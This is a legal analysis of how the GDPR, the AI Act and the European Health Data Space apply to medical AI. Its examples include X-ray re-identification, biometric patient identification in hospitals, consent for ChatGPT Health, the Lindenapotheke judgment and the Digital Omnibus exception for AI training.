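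The network classified 95.55% of the pairs correctly. It recognised 46,434 of the 50,000 pairs that came from the same patient and wrongly matched 889 of the pairs from different patients. A second network searched a collection for the image most similar to a given X-ray, and the closest match came from the same patient 99.6% of the time. In two collections it had not trained on, the figures were 94.4% and 88.2%. New diseases hardly affected recognition, and one version of the first network still recognised 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart. The networks relied mainly on anatomy, such as the shape of the ribs and lungs. Liang (2023), in *X-ray Recognition*, also reported high accuracy with a method modelled on face recognition.

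The accuracy on pairs overstates what an attacker could do with the first network alone. That network wrongly matched 1.8% of the pairs from different people, so comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 images would produce about 2,000 false matches. The search results are more worrying, although a search always returns a closest image, even if the patient is not in the collection. Packhäuser and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker would also need an X-ray of a known person, perhaps from a stolen CD.

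They conclude that deep learning makes chest X-rays "biometric for everyone", like a fingerprint. That is a fair technical description, but the legal definition is narrower. Article 4(14) covers data that "allow" a person to be identified, which is the basis for arguing that every X-ray is biometric data. But the data must also result from specific technical processing, and under recital 51 even a portrait photo, which identifies people far more easily, does not qualify without it. The 128 numbers that the network calculates probably do qualify, but the X-ray in the hospital's archive does not. Even if it did, Article 9(1) would restrict it as biometric data only when someone used it to identify the patient.

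The study matters more for anonymity, because software that links an unnamed X-ray to a named one elsewhere makes it more likely that someone can identify the patient. A hospital that publishes scans with diagnoses should therefore not assume that removing the names takes the scans outside the GDPR.

Packhäuser and colleagues also suggest a benign use, checking whether the same patient appears in two research collections. The check compares bodies to establish whether they belong to the same person, so it is safer to treat it as biometric identification even if it doesn't reveal a name. A research group can rely on the research exception, which covers biometric as well as health data.

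### Identifying patients by face or fingerprint

A hospital may also want to identify patients biometrically to avoid treating the wrong one. The care exception can cover this in principle, because Article 9(2)(h) lifts the prohibition for every category in Article 9(1), not only health data, and making sure the right person gets a treatment is part of providing it. But the processing must be necessary, which is harder to show when the hospital can also ask for a name and date of birth.

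The case for identifying patients by biometrics is strongest in radiotherapy, because patients return many times and radiation given to the wrong person cannot be undone. Before the GDPR, when any use of biometrics in France needed approval from the CNIL, the data protection regulator, it allowed a one-year fingerprint trial for radiotherapy patients in Lille. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, the CNIL required the hospital to ask for consent before taking prints and to destroy the file as soon as treatment ended. *Fingerprints identification of radiotherapy patients* (2012) reported that over 93% of the 1,901 patients in the pilot accepted and that the risk of misidentification was below 0.1%.

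Mistakes have continued in French radiotherapy. *Sécurisation des traitements en radiothérapie*, a safety bulletin from the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), attributes them partly to mix-ups between patients and partly to wrong information in treatment documents. A fingerprint reader can prevent the mix-ups but not the errors in the documents.

The facial recognition system in Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the North African coast, is much harder to justify. Civio's *Spain’s national health service will use facial recognition on 170,000 patients* (2025) reports that staff photograph patients at reception, and software turns each picture into a template stored with the medical record. INGESA, the health service there, has said this will prevent duplicate records, impersonation and treatment errors. It has also talked about billing people who are not entitled to free care.

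INGESA's impact assessment claimed that no less intrusive alternative existed, although the local health cards already carry photographs. The president of Ceuta's medical association knew of no problems in identifying patients. If that is right, INGESA fails the comparative test for necessity. The assessment also concluded that INGESA did not need to consult the AEPD. Article 36 requires consultation when a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards. A doctors' charity told Civio that the cameras could deter people from seeking care, and this risk is greatest for patients who fear being billed.

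No supervisory authority seems to have published a decision under the GDPR on identifying patients biometrically. The closest decisions concern other people:

- **Hospital staff.** In January 2021 the Italian Garante decided the case of Enna's health authority, which recorded employees' attendance by fingerprint. The fine was €30,000, and Studio Valter Franco's *Garante, no all'uso delle impronte digitali dei dipendenti se manca base normativa* (2021) explains that such a system needs a proportionate legal basis with specific safeguards.
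- **Airport passengers.** The AEPD fined the airport operator Aena €10 million for introducing facial recognition without a proper impact assessment, according to Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain’s data watchdog* (2025). Aena said it would go to court.
- **Gym members.** The AEPD also fined a gym €27,000 for making biometric entry compulsory, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes.

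The AEPD allows some uses of biometrics. On 18 July 2025 it accepted biometric access control for premises of the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force, according to the law firm ECIJA's *Nuevo informe jurídico de la AEPD sobre el uso de biometría* (2025). It also considers checking a claimed identity less risky than searching for an unknown one, according to ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control*.

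If a system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, checking a patient against her own template will almost never confuse her with someone else, but searching 170,000 templates will produce 1.7 false matches on average. Opening the wrong medical record could cause the treatment error that the system was meant to prevent.

A hospital therefore has four plausible grounds, depending on the use:

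- **The care exception** suits one-to-one checks before a treatment where a mix-up would be serious, if ordinary checks have demonstrably failed.
- **Explicit consent** works if patients who refuse can show a card instead and get the same care. Spanish law does not exclude consent for biometric data, according to Chambers.
- **Vital interests**, under Article 9(2)(c), could justify a search to identify an unconscious patient in an emergency, but not the creation of the database beforehand.
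- **A specific law** on grounds of substantial public interest is the most suitable basis for a compulsory system that covers a whole population.

The pending GDPR reform may add an exception for biometric verification. Meanwhile, a hospital can reduce the intrusion by storing the biometric template on the patient's own card, deleting it after treatment and keeping billing out of the system.

### The AI Act's wider definition

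Article 3(34) of the AI Act also defines biometric data, but without the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm a person's identification. The omission makes sense because the Act also regulates software that can infer people's emotions or sort them into groups without identifying them. However, under Recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition.

Read literally, the AI Act's definition of biometric data covers the numbers that Face2Gene calculates, even if they could never identify a child. The Act lists "biometric categorisation" by sensitive characteristics as a high-risk use, and sorting faces by genetic syndrome arguably fits this. The examples in recital 16 include age, hair colour and religion but not disease, so the legislators may not have had diagnosis in mind. The question matters most for software sold without approval as a medical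 device, since devices that need an independent assessment are high-risk anyway.

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A university clinic may therefore use software that analyses a student's voice for signs of depression as part of treatment. If the university ran the same software on its lecturers to see who was unhappy at work, it could not credibly claim a medical reason. The ban does not apply outside workplaces and education, but the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, and Article 50 requires whoever uses it to inform the people concerned.

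The medical exception lifts only the AI Act's ban. The clinic still needs an Article 9 exception for what the software infers about the student's health. The care exception will normally apply if the software is necessary for the treatment.

Recital 18 of the Act does not count physical states such as pain and tiredness as emotions. Software that estimates pain from the face of a patient with dementia is therefore not emotion recognition, although the result is still health data. Under the same recital, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. INGESA's contract requires the cameras in Ceuta and Melilla to be able to detect age, gender and expressions. Detecting a frown would not make the system emotion recognition, but using it to flag angry patients would. Neither function is necessary to find the right medical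 record.

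## Health questions put to a chatbot: ChatGPT Health and explicit consent

Face2Gene is a tool for doctors, but when a woman at home photographs her blood results and asks a general chatbot what they mean, no health professional takes part. The company that runs the chatbot therefore needs another exception to the Article 9 prohibition, which in practice means her explicit consent. ChatGPT Health, which the US company OpenAI introduced in January 2026, illustrates how much a company may want to do with such data, and so how much it would have to ask users to consent to in the EU.

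### What ChatGPT Health connects

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. ChatGPT Health let users connect their medical records, Apple Health (the iPhone's store of health and fitness data) and apps such as MyFitnessPal, so it could compare a new test result with older ones or help them prepare for an appointment. OpenAI kept health conversations, files and "memories" (facts saved for later conversations) separate from the rest of the user's account. It said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

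*Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of the general release in the United States, reports that over 70% of early users' health-related conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. OpenAI therefore ended the separation and let ChatGPT draw on connected data in any conversation, for example to allow for a food allergy when suggesting a restaurant.

OpenAI's promise about training its models changed too:

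- In January, it would not train its foundation models on conversations in Health.
- In July, it would not train them on connected records or on conversations that used those records, whatever the user's settings.
- Since November, it still does not train on the connected records, but it may use conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings, according to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026).

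When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, according to its help page *Health in ChatGPT*. Anything from the records that has already appeared in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation.

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health only in the United States. Early access had excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as had the waiting list described in an older OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?* Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported on 17 November that there was no launch date for other countries. OpenAI's announcements and help pages give no reason for the limit.

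The ChatGPT Health privacy notice refers to consumer health data laws in Washington state and Nevada, but not to the GDPR. HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, does not cover the product because it binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, and OpenAI classes ChatGPT Health as a consumer product for personal wellness. Article 9, by contrast, protects health data regardless of who holds them.

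The regional limit affects only the connected product. Someone in Milan can still paste blood results into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation or a rival chatbot, and the GDPR applies in full to the company that receives them.

### When a shopping list is health data

A blood test with a name on it is plainly health data. A question about hay fever tablets or a request for a nut-free restaurant is harder to classify, but two judgments of the Court of Justice have made the category very broad.

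In *OT* (C-184/20), decided on 1 August 2022, the Court considered a Lithuanian law that put declarations of private interests online, where the name of a spouse or partner could reveal the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that the special categories must be read broadly, and that data which reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly receive the same protection as data which state it.

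It applied this to health in *ND v DR* (2024), usually called *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) after the German pharmacy involved. Since 2017 its owner had sold medicines on Amazon that only pharmacies may sell, though some or all of them needed no prescription. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and the details needed to specify the product. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that these were health data and that the owner should have asked for consent first.

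The EU Court of Justice held that an order for medicine can reveal information about the customer's health, because it links the medicine, and therefore its uses, to a person identified by name or address. It is enough that someone could learn about that person's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". Germany's Federal Court of Justice had doubts, because someone who buys cough medicine may be buying it for another person, who may not be identifiable. The Court of Justice answered that a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer suffices, whether or not it needs a prescription.

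The Court added, following an earlier judgment about Meta, that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the controller is trying to obtain sensitive data. If the chatbot tells the woman that her results suggest leukaemia when she has a simple infection, the company has still processed health data about her. The company also cannot defend itself by arguing that it runs a general assistant and never set out to collect medical information.

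The Court's reasoning fits chatbots better than pharmacies. The pharmacist could have inferred something about a customer's health from an order but had no need to. When someone asks a chatbot to explain a low ferritin value (a measure of stored iron), it has to draw a conclusion about their health to answer, and it puts that conclusion in writing.

The judgment leaves the outer limit uncertain because the Court did not say how probable an inference about health must be. A student who asks how insulin works for an essay is probably revealing nothing about her own health, whereas someone who asks thirty questions about insulin doses over two months probably is. Critics can fairly object that almost any purchase or question permits some guess about health, and that a rule covering everything is hard to obey. That objection is weaker when it comes from a company that keeps a long, searchable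 history for each account, since every further question makes the guess more reliable.

In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court also held that the GDPR allows national laws under which a competitor can sue over a breach as an unfair commercial practice. In Germany, the maker of a certified symptom checker could therefore sue to stop a chatbot company from interpreting laboratory results without valid consent, even if no patient or regulator had acted. The maker would still have to show that the breach met the German conditions for unfair competition.

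### Why the care exception fits a pharmacist better than a chatbot

The German appeal court had considered the pharmacy's sales unlawful without the customers' explicit consent. The Court of Justice said the care exception could also apply if the processing is necessary to provide health care. It did not decide whether this pharmacist met the exception's conditions and did not examine professional secrecy.

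Many pharmacists should be able to meet the exception's conditions. A pharmacist is a health professional, the customer buys from the pharmacist, and the pharmacy cannot deliver the right medicine without knowing what was ordered and where to send it. Selling through a marketplace makes secrecy harder, because the marketplace also sees the order, and Article 9(3) requires a professional to be responsible for what happens to it there. The exception would cover only the sale and the advice that goes with it, so the pharmacy would need consent to use the order to advertise hay fever tablets every spring.

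A general chatbot company meets almost none of the conditions for the medical-diagnosis exception. The user's contract is with a software company, whose employees do not normally owe her a legal duty of secrecy. More than 260 physicians helped OpenAI judge what makes a good answer, but none of them is responsible for the answer she receives. A company that tells users its product is not for diagnosis or treatment would also struggle to argue that it must process their data for those purposes.

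A chatbot might serve the purposes listed in the medical-diagnosis exception, since people use chatbots for diagnosis despite the disclaimer, and "preventive medicine" is arguably broad enough to include advice about sleep or cholesterol. But the exception also requires a health professional bound by secrecy, and the chatbot's purpose does not meet that requirement. A company that employed doctors and made them answerable for the advice would have a better case, because it would in effect be running a remote clinic.

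The other exceptions do not help much. Those for public health, research and substantial public interest depend on legislation, and the AI exception that the EU is negotiating would not cover users' prompts. Article 9(2)(e) covers only data that a person has manifestly made public, which excludes private conversations. The vital-interests exception in Article 9(2)(c) applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent.

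### What the company must ask

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data it must also be explicit. According to *Lindenapotheke*, the company must give the person accurate, complete and easily understandable information about the characteristics and purposes of each processing operation. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person agreed, keep the request for consent separate from other matters such as its terms of service, and tell the person before she agrees that she can withdraw her consent.

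A user who uploads blood results to a chatbot obviously wants the software to read them, but the upload is not an express statement of consent, and it does not show whether she accepts storage, review by employees or training. An unticked box beside a sentence such as "I agree that the company may use health information in my conversations to answer my questions" would be much better. Training needs a separate box. Under recital 32, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, so a model-improvement setting that is on by default cannot supply explicit consent for health data, even if users can switch it off.

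In July, OpenAI had ChatGPT ask by default before it used connected records to personalise an answer, and users could allow this once or always. That is close in form to explicit consent. By December the default was "Allow low-risk actions", which OpenAI takes from the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services. In Europe, a general setting would not be specific enough for explicit consent by itself. OpenAI would have to rely on what users agreed to when they connected their records, and the connection screen would need to explain that the data might shape an answer about restaurants, for example.

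The changes in OpenAI's training policy show why specific wording matters. Suppose a European user had agreed in July, when the company promised never to train on conversations that used her records. That agreement could not cover training in November, so the company would have to ask her again and accept a refusal, rather than just update its notice.

Consent is harder to obtain when users raise health matters in ordinary chats. OpenAI found that most health conversations began outside its dedicated health space, and there is no reason to expect Europeans to behave differently. A company could use software to detect health questions and ask for consent then, but detection already involves processing health data. It could instead ask every new user at registration whether it may process any health information that comes up in order to answer. Privacy purists may find this request too general,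 because users do not yet know what they will disclose. It still seems the better solution, provided that the request covers only answering and the company asks again before it connects records, stores memories or trains on anything.

OpenAI limited the July release to adults, but its later help page describes how parents can turn Health off for a teenager's linked account, which implies that teenagers may otherwise use it. If a company relies on consent as its legal basis in the EU, Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent to give or authorise consent for a child under 16, or under a lower age set by the member state, which may not be below 13. Letting parents turn Health off later does not meet that requirement.

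Under the ZQ judgment, the company also needs a legal basis in Article 6(1). This can again be consent or, for the processing needed to answer the user's question, the company's contract with the user.

### Can the service depend on consent?

Under Article 7(4), whether consent is freely given depends particularly on whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. The answer therefore varies with how the company uses the blood results.

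| Use of the blood results | May the company refuse to answer without consent to this use? | What the company must do if the user withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Reading them to answer the question | Yes, because no answer is possible otherwise | Stop and delete the upload |
| Remembering them for later conversations | No | Delete the memories drawn from them as well |
| Letting employees read the conversation to improve answers | No | Stop the review and delete the reviewers' copies |
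| Training the next model | No | Leave them out of further training |

The first consent, which covers the answer, is free enough even when the user is under pressure. Someone who gets a worrying result on a Friday evening and cannot see a doctor until Tuesday may click on anything, but the company did not create that pressure and does not control her access to a doctor as a hospital does. She can refuse without losing any care to which she is entitled. The pressure is still a good reason not to put the training request on the same screen.

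According to its notice, OpenAI also uses the data to prevent fraud and misuse, comply with legal obligations and protect its rights. These uses would be harder to justify in the EU, where Article 9(2)(f) allows a company to process health data to bring or defend legal claims, but not to scan routinely for misuse. A company would have to ask users to consent to that scanning and argue that it is needed for a safe service.

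### Withdrawing consent

Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a user withdraws consent and asks the company to erase her data, Article 17 requires it to do so unless it has another legal ground for keeping the data.

ChatGPT Health would fall short here if OpenAI brought it to Europe unchanged and relied on one consent for all of it. A guided set-up connects the records in a few steps, but to undo everything, the user has to disconnect each source, delete the conversations in which the data appear, delete the memories and turn off model improvement. Part of this is defensible, since someone who disconnects a hospital record may well want to keep a conversation about it. OpenAI could let users choose by asking, when they disconnect a source, whether to delete the related conversations and memories too.

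If a user withdraws consent after the company has trained a model on her conversations, the model may still contain personal data that someone could extract. Hospitals face the same problem when patients withdraw consent.

### Data about somebody else

People also use chatbots to understand a relative's illness. If a man uploads his father's scan report, the health data are his father's, and only his father can consent to the company's use of them. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether the information concerns a platform's user or someone else, such as a family member whom a customer mentions in an order.

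The son does not breach the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. Under recital 18, however, the exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for such activity. The company can ask the son to confirm that his father agrees, but his confirmation is weak proof of the father's explicit consent. The problem is smaller when a parent uploads a small child's results, because a parent can normally consent for the child.

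OpenAI intends the connected version for the user's own records, and advises people to use a separate account, or a separate project with its own memory, for anyone else's. Keeping the records separate stops the chatbot from confusing two patients, but it does not establish that the other person has consented. The company also invites users to add their family history, which is medically sensible because, for example, a mother's breast cancer at 42 affects the assessment of her daughter's risk.

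The rules for a doctor and a chatbot company differ most on family history. A doctor can record a mother's illness in her daughter's file under the care exception, because point (h) does not require the data to be about the patient. A chatbot company would need the mother's explicit consent, which it will almost never have. Read literally, the law would prevent the company from processing a sentence as ordinary as "my mother had breast cancer". The company can reduce the problem by storing only what the answer needs, such as "close relative, breast cancer, before 50", without a name. In a small family, this may still identify one person. Resolving the problem fully would take a court or legislator.

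### The Italian regulator's warning

In 2025 the Garante warned the public about sending medical reports to AI services. According to Carli's *Medical reports*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the regulator was alarmed by how many people were uploading test results and X-rays to generative AI platforms and asking for a diagnosis. It feared that they would lose control of the data and get wrong answers from systems that were neither designed for diagnosis nor put through the checks required for medical devices.

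The Garante advised people to consider whether to share such data, to verify the answers with a doctor, and to check the privacy notice for whether the company deletes their documents or keeps them for training. It noted that many of the best-known services let users choose between the two. It reminded developers that qualified people must supervise AI systems for health at every stage, from training to use, and that its 2023 principles for AI in health services also apply to systems that help people understand medical reports.

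This is sound advice, but most of it relies on patients to protect themselves, while Article 9 puts the duty on the company. Reading a notice once is also weak protection because the terms can change. OpenAI changed its promises about training twice between January and November 2026. Finding the right setting only prevents further uses. If the company never obtained the user's explicit consent, it had no right to process the results at all. The warning contained no such allegation against any company.

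### The same chatbot, offered by a clinic

Suppose instead that a clinic puts a chatbot on its patient portal. It explains the blood results to the woman before her appointment, and her doctor can see the conversation. Even if the software uses the same model as the public chatbot, the legal position is different because the clinic is now the controller, the purpose is her care, and a doctor bound by secrecy is responsible for the processing.

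She does not have to consent, because the care exception applies. The law firm Bird & Bird, summarising the Garante's guidance on platforms that connect doctors and patients, reaches the same conclusion about the data that doctors handle there for diagnosis and care. The clinic must still meet the other conditions for using AI in care. For instance, it could show that the chatbot is necessary with evidence that patients understand their results sooner or better than from a letter.

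The supplier must remain a processor, and the clinic must ensure that the supplier's staff are bound by secrecy, as it would for any outside software. OpenAI points US clinics to separate products, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which support compliance with HIPAA. A European clinic would have to check such a product against Article 9(3) and Article 28 of the GDPR, because HIPAA has different requirements.

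Here too, a named doctor has to take real responsibility by deciding which topics the chatbot may discuss, reading a sample of its conversations, and making sure that a dangerous result reaches a person quickly. A clinic that only links to a public chatbot from its website has taken on none of this, and its patients are in the same position as the woman at home. The clinic should also limit the tool to its patients. If anyone can use it, the clinic will be collecting health data from people who are not in its care, and it would be safer to ask them for explicit consent.

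## New rules on training data: the European Health Data Space and the Digital Omnibus

A clinic may run a chatbot for its patients under the care exception, but the exception seldom covers training the software. Hospitals that train diagnostic tools have so far relied on national law, such as Sweden's statutory duty to improve quality or Germany's Health Data Use Act, and companies have had even less to rely on. From March 2029, developers will be able to apply for patient records under a new EU law, the European Health Data Space. The Digital Omnibus, a reform that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would also add an exception for AI to Article 9 of the GDPR. The Health Data Space will matter more to developers of diagnostic tools, although the Omnibus has been more controversial.

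### How a developer will apply for records

The European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, has been in force since 26 March 2025. Part of it helps patients and doctors open medical records across borders. Chapter IV, on secondary use, obliges hospitals, disease registries, medical device makers and other "health data holders" to supply data when a public authority asks for it. Very small businesses are generally exempt, so many family doctors will not have to take part.

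Article 53 lists the purposes for which someone may apply to use health data. One is scientific research in the health sector, which expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, among them AI systems and the software in medical devices. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and must aim to benefit patients, health professionals or administrators. Companies may apply on the same terms as universities. Article 54 forbids some uses, such as advertising, or decisions that harm people on the basis of their data, for instance by refusing them insurance.

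Suppose a company wants 200,000 chest scans, with the doctors' diagnoses, to train a lung-cancer detector. It would proceed as follows:

1. It applies to the health data access body, an authority that each member state must set up. The company explains its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. If anonymous data would not be enough, it has to say why.
2. The access body has three months to decide. If it agrees, it issues a data permit, which can last up to ten years.
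3. The access body asks the hospitals for the scans, and they have three months to deliver them. The company gets pseudonymised scans, and the key that links them to patients stays out of its reach.
4. Within two more months, the access body opens the data to the company in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system in which the company can work on the scans but from which it cannot copy them.
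5. The company may download only non-personal data, and the access body checks each download. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the company waits eight months before training begins. The access body can extend its own deadline and the hospitals' by three months each, which would bring the wait to fourteen months.

The procedure deals with several of the faults that the UK regulator found at the Royal Free, the London hospital trust that gave DeepMind 1.6 million patient records to test an app. An authority that gains nothing from the project asks how many records the project needs before anyone hands them over, and the developer never holds a copy. Article 61(3) also forbids developers to try to identify patients. The Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (2026), discussed below, gives this as an example of a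 legal ban on re-identification.

### Can the trained model leave the secure environment?

A developer wants the trained model more than the scans themselves. Under Article 73 of the EHDS Regulation, only non-personal data may leave the secure environment, so the developer can take the model out only if it contains no personal data. Sweden's data protection regulator, IMY, treated the exchange of model weights between two hospitals as a disclosure of patient data, because someone might have been able to recover patient records from the weights. A health data access body that applied the same standard could let a company train a model and then refuse to release it.

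That would make little sense of Article 53, because legislators who listed the training of algorithms in medical devices must have expected the algorithms to reach patients. Approving every model for download would be just as odd, since the weights of a badly overtrained model can contain patient records, which would then leave the environment despite all the other safeguards. The EDPB's test for AI models suggests a middle course. The developer would attack its own model inside the environment, for example by checking whether it reveals which patients were in the training set, and submit the results with its download request. A detector that returns one probability per scan should usually pass. A model that generates images or text is riskier, because it may reproduce its training data.

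The environments will also need enough computing power to train imaging models. If they lack it, developers may prefer to buy scans from hospitals under contract, with weaker controls.

### What the regulation settles and what stays national

After the ZQ judgment, anyone who processes health data needs both an Article 9 exception and a legal basis under Article 6. The Health Data Space fully provides only the Article 9 exception.

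According to recital 52, the European Health Data Space Regulation provides the Union law on which the Article 9 exceptions for substantial public interest, care, public health and research depend. A developer with a permit therefore does not need a national research statute or the patients' consent. Under the same recital, member states cannot use Article 9(4) of the GDPR to require consent for data released in this way, except for the sensitive types listed below. This is a considerable change for a company that now has to repeat its legal analysis in every country.

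The Article 6 basis depends on who is processing the data. A hospital that delivers scans to the access body is fulfilling a legal obligation, and the access body is performing a task in the public interest. The developer has to show its own basis when it applies for the data. A company will normally claim legitimate interests, and the regulation's safeguards will help it show that patients' interests do not outweigh its own. A public hospital that applies will need a public-interest task assigned to it by another law.

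Several matters stay with the member states:

- **The decision on each application.** A company that wants scans from three countries can file one application, but each access body decides on the data in its own country.
- **Ethics review**, where national law requires it.
- **Stricter rules for some data**, namely genetic and other molecular data, data from wellness apps and data from biobanks.
- **The way patients opt out**, and whether public bodies may override their choice.

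The Health Data Space would help the two Swedish hospitals that secrecy rules kept from training a readmission model together. Each hospital must deliver its data to the access body, and both could work on the combined set in the secure environment. However, records would leave the hospitals, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

Most of Chapter IV applies from 26 March 2029, but it doesn't cover genetic data, or data from clinical trials and research cohorts, until 26 March 2031. A developer of software like Face2Gene, which needs confirmed genetic diagnoses as well as photographs, may therefore have to wait longer for training data than the maker of a lung-cancer detector.

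### Patients can opt out

Article 71 lets anyone refuse secondary use of their data at any time, without giving reasons, and reverse that refusal later. Each member state must provide a simple way to do both. A refusal applies only to permits that the access body issues afterwards, so a developer who already has a permit can keep using the data.

A member state may allow public bodies with a public health task, and those working for them, to use the data of people who have opted out. Strict conditions apply, for instance that they cannot get the data in time any other way. A company developing its own product cannot use this exception.

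An opt-out, like Germany's public notices, helps only people who have heard of it, but a national opt-out lets a patient refuse once for all future projects. It does not cover every use of a record. A German hospital can train a model on its own patients' records under section 6 of the Health Data Use Act without a permit from an access body, and a patient who wants to stop that has to object to the hospital.

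An opt-out should distort a training set less than requiring consent does, because people who do nothing stay in. It can still leave some groups underrepresented if they opt out more often. If 4% of all patients opted out but 25% of those with HIV did, the developer of a pneumonia detector would have too few scans of people with HIV, who are at higher risk of pneumonia. The developer might not notice, since it won't be told who is missing. Access bodies could help by publishing opt-out rates for broad groups.

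### The AI exception in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as a package to simplify EU digital law. The part that amends the AI Act took effect in July 2026. The part that amends the GDPR is still in negotiation, and it would change Article 9 in three places:

- **Point (k) of Article 9(2)** would lift the prohibition for processing in the context of developing and operating an AI system or model.
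- **Article 9(5)** would attach conditions to point (k). The developer must take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data. If it finds some anyway, it must remove them. If removal takes disproportionate effort, it must at least keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.
- **Point (l) of Article 9(2)** would allow biometric verification where the person concerned controls the data.

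The Commission was responding to a difficulty in training general language models. Developers use huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and some of it contains health data, such as a blogger's account of her chemotherapy. The Court of Justice has held that data which reveal illness only indirectly are also health data, so filters are unlikely to catch all of them. No existing exception fits well. The developer cannot ask the blogger for consent, and although she may have made her own illness public, she cannot do that for a brother whose illness she mentions. On a strict reading, Article 9 makes such training unlawful however careful the developer is.

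In *Digital Regulation*, the law firm Osborne Clarke described the changes as welcome clarifications, not a fundamental reversal of policy. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommended adopting point (k).

The GDPR has so far applied the same rules whatever technique a controller uses, so an exception for one technology would be a change. Point (k) would cover a company that found stray diagnoses in a language model's training data, but not one that found the same diagnoses in an ordinary search index. The best defence of this difference is that a company can quickly delete an index entry but often cannot remove a fact from a model's weights without retraining the model.

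### Why a diagnostic developer cannot use it

Point (k) sounds like the exception that medical AI has lacked, but the Commission never meant it for data that a developer needs. The text of 21 May 2026 from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, makes this explicit. There, point (k) covers only "incidental and residual processing". Recital 33 of the same draft explains the limits:

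- The special categories of data must not be necessary for the purpose, and the developer must not have planned to process them.
- The exception does not cover special categories that a company collects through prompts while people use its system.
- Where special categories are necessary for the purpose, the controller has to rely on the existing exceptions, points (a) to (j), or on other EU law.

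| Who is training | Health data in the training set | Does point (k) of the May text cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general language model | Illnesses mentioned on web pages, despite filters | Yes, if it erases what it finds or, failing that, shields it |
| Maker of a lung-cancer detector | Scans with diagnoses | No, because the detector cannot learn without them |
| Chatbot company | Users' questions about their symptoms | No, because they come from prompts |
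| Hospital that predicts missed appointments | The clinic each patient was due to visit | No, because the hospital knows from the start that it is using them |

The maker of the lung-cancer detector therefore still needs explicit consent, a research law or, from 2029, a permit under the Health Data Space.

The sentence on necessary data is in a recital, which does not bind, but the operative words leave little room to argue around it. A company that requested 200,000 scans from hospitals could not call them incidental, and Article 9(5) would also require it to erase them as soon as it noticed them.

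The member states' position of 21 October 2026, document ST 14756/26, keeps the exception narrow. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises it for a German AI news site. Health data may be in the training set only incidentally and as a residue, and companies may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, stop them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The summary does not mention prompts or necessary data. This makes no difference for diagnostic tools, because the ban on deliberate collection already excludes their training data. Without the sentence on prompts, however, a chatbot company might argue that it never set out to collect the health data in its users' conversations. A company that invites health questions, as OpenAI does, would find that hard to argue.

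Point (k) could still help hospitals indirectly, because it covers operation as well as development. Software that writes up consultations often runs on a general language model, which may retain other people's health data from its training. A hospital that uses such software today has no obvious exception for that data, but point (k) would provide one if the conditions in Article 9(5) were met. The hospital would still need the care exception to process what the patient says.

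*The Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the European digital rights network EDRi, still listed the treatment of sensitive data in AI as a danger after the Council's first draft had removed many others. The worry is reasonable, because a company that filters too little at the start can later argue that cleaning the finished model would mean rebuilding it, and under the May text that argument can succeed. The text partly addresses this by making the exception depend on measures the company took beforehand, which it must document and regularly test. Whether this works will depend on regulators asking for the documents.

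### Legitimate interest is a separate dispute

Most of the public debate has been about Article 6. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, under which developing and operating AI could count as a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have had to show that the processing was necessary, weigh their interest against people's rights, minimise the data they used, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object.

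The member states changed their position on Article 88c more than once. Their second draft, in April 2026, explicitly rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This went further than the EU's data protection authorities had asked. Agence Europe noted that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had accepted the idea in Joint Opinion 2/2026, issued in February, provided safeguards were added. The May text moved a version of the rule to a recital. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that a new draft brought the provision back in September. The October position contains it as Article 88bis.

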